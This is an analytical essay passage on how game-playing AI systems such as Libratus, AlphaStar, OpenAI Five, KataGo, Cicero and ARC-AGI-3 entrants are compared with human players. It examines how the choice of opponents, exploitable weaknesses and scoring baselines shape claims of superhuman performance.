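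This partly answers the complaint about the pool, because a strategy that nobody can exploit would not lose to specialists, whoever took part in the original study. But local best response can reveal weaknesses without proving there are none, and a better search might have found one it missed. The direct evidence about top specialists comes from Libratus.

Two of the four specialists had played in a 2015 tournament in which professionals beat an earlier program, Claudico, according to Communications of the ACM. All four had 20 days to look for weaknesses in Libratus. But each night the program worked out better responses to some of the bet sizes its opponents had used most, choosing sizes that its existing strategy covered poorly, so a weakness the humans found one day might be gone the next. Two years after the Libratus match, another program by Brown and Sandholm, Pluribus, beat professionals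 at six-player poker.

### StarCraft

In January 2019 DeepMind showed recordings of its program AlphaStar winning 5–0 against each of two professional players of StarCraft II, a video game in which players build armies and fight in real time. Each player controls one of three races with quite different units. AlphaStar could only play as Protoss against Protoss, so Dario Wünsch, known as TLO, who normally played Zerg, had to use a race that was not his speciality. Grzegorz Komincz, known as MaNa, was a Protoss specialist, so his defeat was much better evidence that AlphaStar could beat professionals playing their strongest race.

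Critics objected to how AlphaStar saw and controlled the game. In the recorded matches it received information about everything visible on the map at once, while a person has to move a camera to see different areas. It made fewer actions per minute on average than either professional, but in battles it could briefly act with a speed and precision that people can't match. DeepMind replied that AlphaStar shifted its attention between parts of the map about 30 times a minute, similar to the two professionals. This answers part of the objection, but an average is a poor measure of what happens in the crucial seconds of a battle.

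DeepMind then trained a version that had to move a camera, and Komincz beat it in a live game. He kept attacking its base with a small force, and AlphaStar repeatedly pulled its army back to respond. It may have lost because the new version had trained for only seven days, because the camera made the game harder, or because Komincz had already played five games against AlphaStar. He had faced a different version in each of those games, which made it difficult to find a weakness and use it again. A later version reached the top league on the game's public servers.

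### When anyone can try

OpenAI (2019) noted that AlphaStar and its own program, OpenAI Five, had both beaten good professionals in private and then lost live matches. OpenAI Five played Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. After the program's losses in 2018, OpenAI trained it with eight times as much computation. On 13 April 2019, OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0.

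Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) report in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the program played a restricted version of the game. The program supported only 17 of the 117 characters, and the researchers removed items that let a player control several units at once. The program also received the state of the game as data instead of reading a screen, though the researchers think this gave it no significant advantage over people.

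OpenAI also recognised that beating champions doesn't show whether a program can handle everything people might try, so it let the public play against its program from 18 to 21 April, in an event called the Arena. Before the event opened, the machine-learning researcher Alex Irpan (2019) predicted that somebody would find a gimmicky strategy that the program had trouble handling.

OpenAI Five won 7,215 of 7,257 competitive games, or 99.4%. In 3,140 of those wins the humans abandoned the game, often because they were losing or disliked their position after hero selection. Excluding those games, the program won 4,075 of 4,117, or 99.0%. GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* presents the percentage of games as a percentage of players, as Berner and colleagues also do at one point. Of the 3,193 human teams, 29, or 0.9%, won at least once.

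One of those 29 teams won ten of the 42 human victories, as Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reports. ONE Esports describes this as a ten-game winning streak and explains the team's tactics. Its players avoided group battles, spread out to attack buildings, and intercepted the computer-controlled soldiers that the program needed to break through their defences. They also used invisibility, which OpenAI Five handled badly, and bought items that let them destroy the main building quickly once they had exposed it.

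If every team had a 0.6% chance in every game, almost certainly nobody would have won ten in a row. Even a team with a 50% chance in each game would do so only about once in a thousand attempts. The program's 99.4% win rate therefore describes the Arena as a whole fairly well but is a very poor guide to its chances against the team that won ten in a row. OpenAI had switched off the program's learning for the event, according to WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena*, so a method that worked once could work again.

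Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, said that nobody had found an easy exploit of the kind that beats ordinary game bots. The winners' skill supports this. The first humans to win, after 459 games, were a professional team from Thailand, and the 115 people who won a competitive game had an average rating of about 6,500. OpenAI estimated that a rating of 5,000 put a player at about the 95th percentile. Irpan was right that the program had a weakness, but exploiting it took considerable skill.

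OpenAI retired the program from competition and later trained a stronger version that beat the original in more than 98% of games. That figure comes from games between the two programs, so it does not show whether the team that won ten games could also have beaten the new version.

### Beating KataGo without playing well

Go is a clearer case because researchers searched for the weakness systematically. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program, an adversary, solely to beat KataGo, which did not learn from the games. The adversary learned only from its own moves, and while planning it could query KataGo's neural network to predict KataGo's replies. It started against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

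The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules used for computer Go. This worked only when KataGo did little or no searching ahead. Wang and colleagues blocked it with a simple rule and trained a second adversary, which got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then surrounded and captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often dropped only a move before the capture.

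This adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against a KataGo setting that Wang and colleagues estimate to be much stronger than the best humans. When they let KataGo search 10 million steps per move, which takes over an hour on good home hardware, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

Amateurs could still beat the adversary because it otherwise played badly. No set of Elo ratings can describe these results, because it would have to place the adversary above KataGo, KataGo above amateurs, and amateurs above the adversary.

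People could exploit the same weakness. Kellin Pelrine, a co-author and strong amateur whom the paper calls a Go expert, learned the method by studying the adversary's games. Without a computer's help, Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Pelrine even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. Shin, a far better player, needed a two-stone head start himself to win by ordinary means. Other people have since used the attack on several more programs, including Leela Zero and FineArt.

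KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its practice games from positions where such a ring was forming. The original adversary soon stopped winning. After Wang and colleagues trained it further, it began winning again with a slightly different version of the same trick. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested newer networks and a defence of their own. The table gives results for adversaries trained against the network in question or a close relative. More search steps make KataGo stronger.

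| Network | Training against the attack | Search steps per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | None | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Some practice games start with rings | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | More of the same | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | The same, plus positions from newer attacks | 65,536 | 56% |
| Tseng and colleagues' version | Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |

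The adversaries trained for different lengths of time, so the rates do not show a steady trend. In each case the defended program handled the attacks it had practised against but remained vulnerable to new ones. After the nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues trained an adversary that had not played any of the intermediate versions. It used less than 5% as much training computation as the defended program and won 81% of games when that program searched 512 steps per move. Another adversary beat the December 2023 network in 91% of games at the same setting without using rings. It induced KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit, then used a rule against repeating positions to stop KataGo from recovering.

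Tseng and colleagues also suspected that the weakness came from KataGo's type of neural network, which evaluates the board by combining small local patterns. They trained a Go program that used a vision transformer instead, and the ring attack beat that too. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the new program is just short of superhuman strength. The remaining suspected cause is self-play, since a program that never builds or attacks such rings gets little practice at judging them.

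Attacks seem to require more resources as defences are added, and Wang and colleagues thought that enough defence might eventually make them impractical. Tseng and colleagues, whose work was published in its final form in 2025, had not reached that point. The 2026 match in Seoul did not settle whether newer versions of KataGo have the same problem, since Shin won by protecting his territory, not by capturing rings.

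### Average strength and the weakest point

KataGo can be superhuman on average and still lose to an amateur who exploits a weakness. A short match estimates the program's average result against a few strong, mostly unprepared people, while repeated attempts are a search for the strategy that exploits it most. Training a program to win more often against ordinary opponents raises that average but may not fix its worst weakness.

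A staged match can easily miss a weakness. If OpenAI had invited ten teams at random from the 3,193 in the Arena, there would have been a 91% chance that none of the 29 teams that beat OpenAI Five was among them, in which case it would have looked unbeatable.

Besides providing a larger sample, the Arena let later teams build on what earlier ones had learned, because players discussed the program's weaknesses on Reddit and Discord. Pelrine similarly began with a method that a computer had already found. People may be able to use a winning strategy that they could never have discovered themselves.

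Average strength is the right measure for someone who wants a practice partner or help analysing a game, and professionals still use programs like KataGo for both. The weakest point matters more when opponents can study a program and profit from its mistakes. Wang and colleagues give automated financial trading as an example of a system where a comparable failure could be very costly.

Human champions also have weaknesses, which their rivals study. An adversary that could play millions of games against an unchanging copy of Lee Sedol might well find a way to beat him every time. These results show that programs are exploitable under that kind of test, but nobody can run it on a person, so the results do not prove that the best programs are more exploitable than the best people.

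Programs and people still make different kinds of mistakes. Tseng and colleagues call a program "human robust" if opponents cannot make it commit game-losing blunders that a human would avoid. KataGo fails this test, since even a novice can quickly learn to defend against the ring attack. People can also adjust after a loss, as Shin did between his first and second games. The people running the tests chose to keep OpenAI Five and the KataGo networks fixed while their opponents experimented. Libratus, by contrast, revised its strategy overnight, and four specialists with 20 days to study it still lost.

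## Anonymous play on public game servers

Lee Sedol and the four poker specialists knew they were playing a machine. Researchers can instead give a program an ordinary account on a public game server and let it play whoever turns up. Its opponents are then dozens of unknown people playing as they normally would, rather than one or two famous players. Cicero's run on webDiplomacy.net is unusually easy to examine because Bakhtin and colleagues published every participant's average score.

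### Cicero's score and rank

Diplomacy players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. A player who gains 18 centres wins outright and receives the whole score. If nobody did, Cicero's games stopped at the end of the game year 1908, and each player's share of the score was proportional to the square of their centre count. If the centres split 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3 and 1, the leader gets 32% and the runner-up 24.5%. Cicero averaged 25.8% over its 40 games, slightly more than the runner-up in that example, and its 82 opponents averaged 12.4%. The paper's abstract reports that Cicero scored more than double the human average.

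The seven players' shares always add up to 100%, so the average share is 14.3%. Cicero's 25.8% left 74.2% for the other six, or 12.4% each, so its good results lowered the human average as well as raising its own. Cicero scored about 2.1 times its opponents' average, but 1.8 times the average for all seven players. In general, a player with share *s* has 6*s*/(1 − *s*) times the average of the other six, which reaches 2 when *s* is only 25%. A player who scored double the seven-player average, 28.6%, would have 2.4 times their opponents' average. Both of Cicero's ratios are correct, but 1.8 better measures how far above average it was.

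Cicero ranks tenth of 83 players in the full table (top 12%). Six of the nine people above it had played one game each and scored between 35% and 49%. Without the one-game players, Cicero ranks fourth of 46 (top 9%). Among the 19 who played at least five games, it ranks second (top 11%), behind someone who averaged 35.1% over 11 games. The published "top 10%" comes from the most favorable of these three rankings, though the differences are small.

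These counts cover only games that included Cicero, so a "one-game" player may have been a league regular who faced it once. The 37 one-game players were not much weaker as a group, averaging 10.7% against 12.7% per game for Cicero's other opponents. But their scores varied far more. Thirteen of them scored nothing, and six outscored Cicero. Leaving them out improved Cicero's rank mainly because it removed a few people with one excellent result.

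The ranking is also slightly unfair to the humans, because all their scores come from games against Cicero, which never had to play against itself. If a player's expected share is their strength divided by the total strength of all seven players, and an average opponent has a strength of 1, Cicero's 25.8% implies a strength of 2.1. The repeat player just below it averaged 24.5% against a field that included Cicero, which implies 2.3, and the next two come out level with Cicero. On this rough model, Cicero would be between fifth and seventh of 46, just outside the top 10%. The 24.5% average rests on only six games, so luck could easily reverse the order of that player and Cicero.

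Cicero also won an eight-game tournament with 21 participants within the league. Participants could play up to six games and were ranked by the average of their best three. Only six played at least five. If scores were normally distributed, a player's best three of six games would average 0.7 standard deviations above their typical game, while someone who played only three would get no boost. The rule rewards frequent play, so the 40-game average is better evidence of Cicero's strength than the tournament win.

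### Who played in the league

Markus Zijlstra, who ran the league with Karthik Konath, described it in the hobby magazine Diplomacy World (2022). Both men co-wrote the Cicero paper. They launched the blitz format in July 2022 and opened it to anyone. Within about two and a half months, the league had over 200 members and had completed more than 50 games. Cicero had played 40 by mid-October, so it probably took part in a large share of the league's games.

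Cicero joined about a month after the league's full launch, when nobody had much practice at this exact format, though its elements were familiar. Zijlstra points out that people had played Diplomacy online with five-minute turns for years, and that European face-to-face tournaments also tend to stop early.

The paper and its supplement give little information about the players' experience. On 8 December 2022, during a question-and-answer session on Reddit, the user edwardzachary785 asked how the team had found its opponents and ensured a mix of skill levels. MetaAI_Official, the team's account, replied that the league included new players as well as more experienced ones who had done well in other tournaments. A second reply credited Zijlstra with ensuring "a good balance". Neither reply gave the number of new players or the names of the tournaments.

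Another user, Specialist-Regret241, a self-described "generally crap player", claimed to have played three games with Cicero and done better than it in two. This user also thought the range of skill was wide, but doubted that the opponents included anyone Diplomacy players consider to be at the top of the game, and added that some people involved in testing and designing Cicero were "pretty good". This is one anonymous person's recollection, but it fits the team's own answer. The league result therefore supports the claim that Cicero was well above average in a mixed, open league, but it is little evidence of how Cicero would do against the world's best.

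### When players knew about the machine

In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) tested Cicero again and told the players they would face a computer. They recruited people from Diplomacy forums and paid them at least $70 for a game of about three hours. Each of the 24 games had two to four people, and copies of Cicero filled the other seats. Players had ten minutes for each turn, twice as long as in the league. Before negotiating, they entered their planned moves, so the researchers could check whether a conversation had changed those plans. Players also labelled messages as truthful or deceptive and guessed which opponents were machines.

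Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, but it held 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 games if every seat had had the same chance. Cicero won from 20% of its seats and people won from 6% of theirs. Luck alone would produce a result at least this favourable to Cicero about 1% of the time, so its advantage is probably real. The size of the advantage varied widely by country. Cicero averaged 7.9 supply centres to people's 1.0 when playing Austria, but only 4.1 to 3.9 when playing Italy.

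This setting differed from the league in its mix of players as well as in disclosure. Each person played with at most three other humans and at least three copies of Cicero, so the result doesn't show how one copy would do among six people who knew about it.

Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that Cicero won more through tactics than through communication. Part of their evidence comes from 180 games between copies of Cicero, in which three copies could send messages and four could not. Playing France instead of Russia, a power of middling strength, added 2.8 supply centres. The most useful kind of communication added only 0.2, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 0.9.

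In the games with people, the researchers counted an attempt at persuasion as successful if the recipient dropped their original plan and made the suggested move. Humans succeeded in 21.1% of their attempts on other humans and 8.6% of their attempts on Cicero. Cicero succeeded in 10.9% of its attempts on humans. The researchers counted attempts with software that misses some and wrongly flags others, though about four in five of the successes it reported were correct.

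Cicero may have persuaded fewer people partly because players distrusted machines. They could identify it fairly reliably by the end of a game. They labelled 14.4% of its messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other humans, although by a rough automatic measure Cicero broke its commitments less often than humans did. Players also admitted to lying in about 5.3% of their messages to Cicero and 2.0% of those to humans.

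The league data provide a partial check, since players there did not know which games included a machine. In Diplomacy, one player's unit can support another's move, but the support is useful only if the other player makes that move. Bakhtin and colleagues counted 2.6 such coordinated moves per game for Cicero and 3.5 for human players. The orders Cicero planned before any dialogue would have produced 2.1, so negotiation did help it coordinate. Cicero scored as well as strong players in the league, but its negotiation apparently did not match theirs, even with its identity hidden.

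Newer language-model players have mostly faced other programs. *DipLLM* (2025) tests a model trained for Diplomacy without dialogue and reports an average score of 23.0% against a pool of programs that includes a simplified version of Cicero. This is close to Cicero's own 25.8%, but Cicero earned that score against people. The models in *Democratizing Diplomacy* played only against six copies of Devstral-Small, a fairly small open model.

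### StarCraft, Stratego and Generals.io

Three other programs have earned places on public rankings. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) tested the later version of AlphaStar on Battle.net, the game's official server. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues, 2022) tested DeepNash on the games site Gravon. In Stratego, each player arranges an army of 40 pieces whose types the opponent cannot see. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) used the public rankings of Generals.io, an online game in which players expand their territory across a partly hidden map and try to capture each other's base.

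| Program | Who plays there | Games counted | Result | People ranked above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero | Blitz Diplomacy league with over 200 members | 40 | 4th of 46 with more than one game | 3 |
| AlphaStar | About 90,000 ranked players on the European server | 90 | Above 99.8% | About 135 |
| DeepNash | Stratego players on Gravon, including some of the strongest | 50 | 3rd | 2 |
| Generals.io agent | Active community of several thousand | 1,147 | 1st in ten weekly rankings | None |

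AlphaStar's 99.8% is the share of players rated below it, not the share it beat. Vinyals and colleagues estimated its rating from 90 games, 30 with each of the game's three races, of which it won 61. The server chose opponents close to its own level, so it met at most 90 of the 90,000 people in the comparison pool, and most of its opponents were very strong. The pool left out people who had not played enough to have a rank and those who played only on other regional servers.

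AlphaStar's rating was 6,275 as Protoss, 6,048 as Terran and 5,835 as Zerg. Dario Wünsch, the professional who had lost to an earlier version while playing his weaker race, had a rating of 6,336. The paper gives the chance that a player rated *r* beats one rated *r*′ as roughly

*P* = Φ((*r* − *r*′)/568)

so AlphaStar would be expected to win 46% of its games against someone with Wünsch's rating as Protoss, and 19% as Zerg. The server placed it among professionals, some of whom were better. According to Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*, AlphaStar couldn't beat the world's best player, and the computer scientist Dave Churchill thought it was not close to that level. DeepMind nonetheless considered its StarCraft challenge complete.

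The public summaries of the two best-known results differ in how carefully they describe the comparison group. DeepMind (2019) wrote that AlphaStar ranked above "99.8% of active players on Battle.net", but left out that the figure covered only ranked players in Europe. Meta AI kept the condition that Cicero's rank was among people who had played more than one game, and repeated it in a footnote.

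DeepNash played 50 games over two weeks in April 2022 and won 42. It ranked third on Gravon both for that year and of all time, with an all-time rating of 1778, behind players rated 1876 and 1823. The ranking supports Perolat and colleagues' description of this as human expert level, but not a claim that DeepNash surpassed the best humans. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) write in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* that people remained superior at Stratego despite this work.

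Their own program, Ataraxos, has since overtaken DeepNash and the top humans. They tested it openly over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, who has won four world championships and more Dutch titles than anyone else. Niemeijer had time to prepare between games and knew that Ataraxos would not adapt to him. He earned a $1,000 fee, plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. Ataraxos won 15 games, drew four and lost one. It then won 38 of 40 games against people attending the 2025 world championship. Beating Niemeijer this heavily is stronger evidence of superhuman play than another high place on Gravon. The 40 extra games make it less likely that Ataraxos was simply suited to one opponent's style.

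### Merits and limits of anonymity

When a program plays anonymously, people treat it as they would a human player, which matters most in games that depend on cooperation. People who know that one player is a machine may single it out for attack, as some players in Meta's earlier experiments tried to do. The players in Wongkamjan and colleagues' study lied to Cicero more often than to each other. Two-player games allow no alliances, but people may still play differently against a machine, for instance by trying strange openings.

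Programs also face a greater variety of opponents on public servers. AlphaStar played two professionals in its show matches, but on the server it faced dozens of strong players with their own habits and favourite strategies. These players were playing for their usual reasons, so the researchers did not have to guess what prize would make them try hard. The researchers also could not make the program look better by choosing its opponents.

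With anonymous play, readers learn little about the people who lost. The Cicero table gives each person's score and number of games but no name, rating or record elsewhere. Beating someone who took up Diplomacy last month counts as much as beating a tournament winner. Server ratings reduce this problem when players have long records, as AlphaStar's opponents did on Battle.net. Cicero's league was too new to provide such records.

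Opponents also have little chance to adapt. Cicero's 40 games had 240 places for humans, filled by 82 people, so each person met it about three times on average. Two people met it 11 times, but players couldn't see usernames during a game and had no reason to suspect that they were facing the same machine each time. A weakness like those in OpenAI Five and KataGo could easily have gone unnoticed. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge this limit for AlphaStar, writing that their conditions "do not directly measure its susceptibility to exploitation under repeated play".

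Hiding names in Diplomacy affects how people play as well as how the AI is tested. Zijlstra writes in Diplomacy World that blitz players betray each other often, partly because nobody can hold it against them in the next game. They also have no old friendships to rely on. This may have suited Cicero, which did not model how its messages would affect its relationships over the long term. In a league where people know each other and play for months, this limitation could be a serious handicap.

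Secrecy also becomes harder to keep as the number of games grows, and a precise rating requires many games. DeepMind had to stop one round of testing early because players had worked out which accounts belonged to AlphaStar. According to Scientific American, the players noticed three accounts that had played exactly the same number of games over a similar period, and replays showed actions that would be almost impossible for a person. DeepMind then spread the final games over several accounts.

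Anonymous play also raises the ethical problem of consent. StarCraft players could choose whether they might be matched against AlphaStar, and most agreed. WebDiplomacy told its users in general terms that it took part in AI research, but Cicero's opponents learned only afterwards that they had played against it. Meta then asked them for permission to publish their conversations. Asking beforehand is fairer to the players, though it can make the pool less representative and encourages players to try to identify the AI.

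Researchers can combine a public ranking with repeated games against known experts, as Straka and colleagues did. Their Generals.io agent won 82.5% of its ranked games over two months, and 70% of those against players with ratings of 100 or more. It also beat the two strongest humans 189–67 and 32–18, or 74% and 64% of the time. The 50-game series leaves some doubt about the size of the agent's advantage over that player. The 256-game series is more convincing because it gave a top player far more opportunity to find a weakness than any of Cicero's opponents had.

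## Recruited novices, students and experts

Researchers who recruit players themselves, instead of relying on a public server, can select them by experience, set the rules and pay them to try hard. They also choose how strong the human players are, which can determine in advance whether a system will look superhuman.

### Atari and its single tester

Games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977, became a standard test for programs that learn by trial and error. In *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (2015), Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues at DeepMind compared their program DQN with one professional games tester, who had practised each game for about two hours. The tester's results became the usual human baseline, and later researchers reported a *human-normalised score*:

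score = (agent − random)/(human − random)

Here *agent* is the program's points in a game, *human* is the tester's points, and *random* is the points earned by pressing buttons at random. Random play therefore scores 0% and the tester 100%. If random play earns 100 points, the tester 300 and the program 700, the program scores 300%. The formula puts games with very different point systems on one scale, but it can give very large percentages for a game in which the tester barely beat random play.

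Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, replaced the tester with the human world record, which they found for 58 of 61 games. On a scale where the tester's score is 100%, the median record was about 4,400%. Rainbow, then a leading program, had a median of about 200%, which looks like twice human performance. When the record was set as 100% instead, the same published results gave Rainbow a median of 4.2%, and it beat the record in only two games.

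For a single game, the conversion divides the program's score by the record. A program at 200% in a game whose record is 4,400% has reached 200/4,400, or 4.5%, of the record. Rainbow's play was the same in both calculations.

Toromanoff and colleagues call the old baseline "beginner," while DeepMind had called the tester a professional. Both descriptions are fair, because the tester was paid to play games and two hours is very little practice compared with what a record holder puts into one game.

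World records also have problems as a baseline. Each is the best of an unknown number of attempts, and different people hold them, so nobody plays at record level across all 58 games. Rainbow's games stopped after 30 minutes, while record holders had played for several hours. In games where a program never dies, its points grow roughly in line with the time allowed. However, the time limit explains little of the gap. Toromanoff and colleagues retrained Rainbow under stricter rules, which included randomly repeating some of its actions so that it could not memorise a winning sequence. Removing the time limit then raised its median score only from 2.6% to 2.8% of the record.

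In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 beat the tester in all 57 games of the usual set. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) argued that such programs were still far from superhuman, because a superhuman player should beat people in both final score and speed of learning. Programs have since improved on both. EfficientZero (2021) exceeded the tester's median result after only two hours of play per game. In *Learnable Behavior Control* (2023), Fan, Zhuang and colleagues reported beating 24 human world records, fewer than half of the total, though with far more practice.

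### First-time players of ARC-AGI-3

For its human comparison group, the ARC Prize Foundation tested hundreds of members of the public in San Francisco. It did not select them for skill at puzzles or tell them that the games were meant for testing AI. It gave each person one attempt at a game, prompted them to wrap up after 20 minutes and stopped them at 30.

Humans can solve 100% of the ARC-AGI-3 games only in the sense that at least two people finished each one. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists results for the 25 public games, in which 145 of 342 attempts (42%) succeeded. In 15 of these games, most people who tried failed. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but in two others only 2 of 14 and 2 of 12 did.

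The same data give a rough idea of how the testers would have scored under the rules for AI. Later levels count for more, and the score for a game can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. For the five public games that exactly ten people tried, ARC Prize lists how far each person got. The average tester could have scored at most 67% across those games, and less if they used more actions than the baseline. The private games that determine official AI scores are harder for both people and machines, so the average tester would probably score lower there.

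The earlier *ARC-AGI-2* has the same ambiguity. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a forum post, points out that the benchmark's 100% human score means at least two people solved each task, at least in part. The post's author knew of nobody who had scored 100% on the 120 tasks used to rank AI systems.

ARC Prize also had to choose whose efficiency an AI must match on ARC-AGI-3. At the launch in March 2026, the standard for each game was the second-best of ten first-time players. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* says the foundation left out the top player to avoid relying on an outlier. On 14 April, the standard became the median player on each level, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026). The foundation had found at least one level where an unlucky early choice made a low action count impossible, so a very good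 human result partly reflected luck.

ARC Prize says the update, which also raised the cap on each level's score, added only about half a percentage point to scores. The increase was small because AI systems were doing so badly in April, and the choice of person matters much more for systems near human efficiency. The score is the squared ratio of human to AI actions. If the second-best person needs 20 actions on a level and the median person needs 30, switching the standard from the second-best person to the median raises the score of an AI that takes 300 actions from 0.4% to 1%, and that of an AI that takes 30 from 44% to 100%.

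Only people who completed a level count towards its median. Nearly everyone completed a game's first level, but only two out of about a dozen completed the last level of the hardest games. The comparison pool therefore becomes more select as the levels get harder and count for more. A forum user, momom2, raises the related objection that the human standard may be close to the best possible play in one game and quite loose in another, so equal scores can reflect unequal performances.

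AI systems went from almost nothing to a full score within eight months:

| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Opus 4.6 scored highest of the four models tested at launch. The May figure comes from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* gives 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which came between GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes ARC Prize's results for GPT-6.2 Astra.

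The two setups differ in what the model remembers. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that in the standard setup, a model keeps only the notes it writes. The adapted setup, which uses software features designed by the model's developer, also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. The standard setup is better for comparing models from different companies because they all get the same interface. The adapted one seems closer to the position of the human testers, who could remember their unwritten thoughts from one move to the next.

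Even an AI score of 70.3% may be higher than the average tester would get, since the average tester scored at most 67% on the five easier public games. A reader who sees "humans 100%, AI 70%" could easily conclude that the average tester would do better than the AI.

An AI can also earn a full score without matching the median person's efficiency on every level, although ARC Prize writes that it must. A level can earn up to 132%, and the surplus can make up for a less efficient level in the same game. GPT-6 Astra did come close to the stricter standard. At its highest reasoning setting, with the adapted setup, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels and 52% fewer per level on average. *OpenAI翻车！GPT-6.2 Astra被批“史上最差”，内部员工连夜弃用* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra used 64% fewer actions than the human baseline on the 25 public games.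 Results on those games are weaker evidence because anyone can study the games in advance.

Counting actions favours a player who thinks for a long time before each move, because thinking doesn't count as an action. The human testers had little reason to play that way, since they got their bonus for finishing a game, however many moves it took, and had to stop after half an hour. They cost roughly $13 per attempted game before bonuses, while GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 each. The result supports a claim that the model learns unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most first-time players, but not that it does so more cheaply.

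### Guessing what other people will guess

In some tests of strategic reasoning, the best move itself depends on the pool. Economists ask a group of people to choose a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the group's average. Someone who expects the others to choose at random predicts an average of 50 and chooses 33. Someone who expects everyone to reason that way chooses 22, and so on. After *k* steps of this reasoning the guess is

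50 × (2/3)ᵏ

which approaches 0. If everyone chooses 0, nobody can gain by choosing anything else, so 0 is the game's equilibrium.

Real people stop well before that. *A Bayesian hierarchical model for inferring player strategy types* (2014) describes their thinking as an instinctive first guess followed by a few such steps. The number of steps depends on who they are. In *One, Two, (Three), Infinity*, Bosch-Domènech, Montalvo and colleagues (2002) compared laboratory experiments, most of them with students, to newspaper contests and trials among game theorists. The table gives rounded averages and two columns calculated from them.

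| Pool | Average guess | Steps of reasoning | Best guess against this pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory participants | 35 | 0.9 | 23 |
| Newspaper readers | 23 | 1.9 | 15 |
| Game theorists | 17 | 2.7 | 11 |

The readers of business and science publications had days to think, so ability alone does not explain the differences. The last column shows why a lower guess is not always better. A player who chooses 0 against a large group of students because it is the equilibrium has misjudged them, and will lose to anyone who chooses 23.

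Early language models did badly by any of these standards. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025), people played a three-player version against GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, which are several generations old. Both models chose 50, the number a person would start from before doing any strategic reasoning. When two opponents choose 50, any guess from 0 to 49 wins.

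Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025), in *Strategizing with AI*, repeated several of the classic experiments with newer models. Most of the models guessed lower than the human groups, and they changed their guesses according to how sophisticated their opponents were supposed to be. These changes are better evidence of strategic skill than the low guesses, because they involve predicting how a particular group will play. But the opponents were simulated, so the study doesn't show how often the models would have won money against real students or game theorists.

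The models had more trouble with two players. In that version the lower number always wins, so a player who chooses 0 can never lose and doesn't need to predict the other player's choice. The models still failed to choose 0 reliably. Most people also fail to choose it, and Grosskopf and Nagel (2008), in *The Two-Person Beauty Contest*, found that this was true even of professionals at academic conferences. A model that doesn't choose 0 has made a clear mistake in logic, but it may have done no worse than the experts.

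Instructions can make it unclear what such a test measures. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025) uses the two-player version and tells the model both to act as a human player and to maximise its earnings. *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) likewise asks for the behaviour of "a human decision maker", in a version with 11 players and a target of four-thirds of the average. A model that answers 33 in the two-player game may have reasoned poorly, or may have imitated an ordinary person quite well. Researchers should ask the model to win if they want to compare skill, and to imitate a stated group if they want a stand-in for human participants.

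### Wargames with national security experts

In a wargame, people take the roles of officials in an imagined crisis and decide what to do. Wargames usually have no score like those in Atari or the guessing game, so a difference between a language model's choices and experts' choices does not by itself show which choices were better.

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) had national security experts play a wargame about a conflict between the United States and China. The game had two rounds of decisions and 21 possible actions. The researchers then had language models simulate teams of players in the same game. The simulated players and the experts agreed on about half of the actions. They differed systematically on the rest, in ways that depended on the model.

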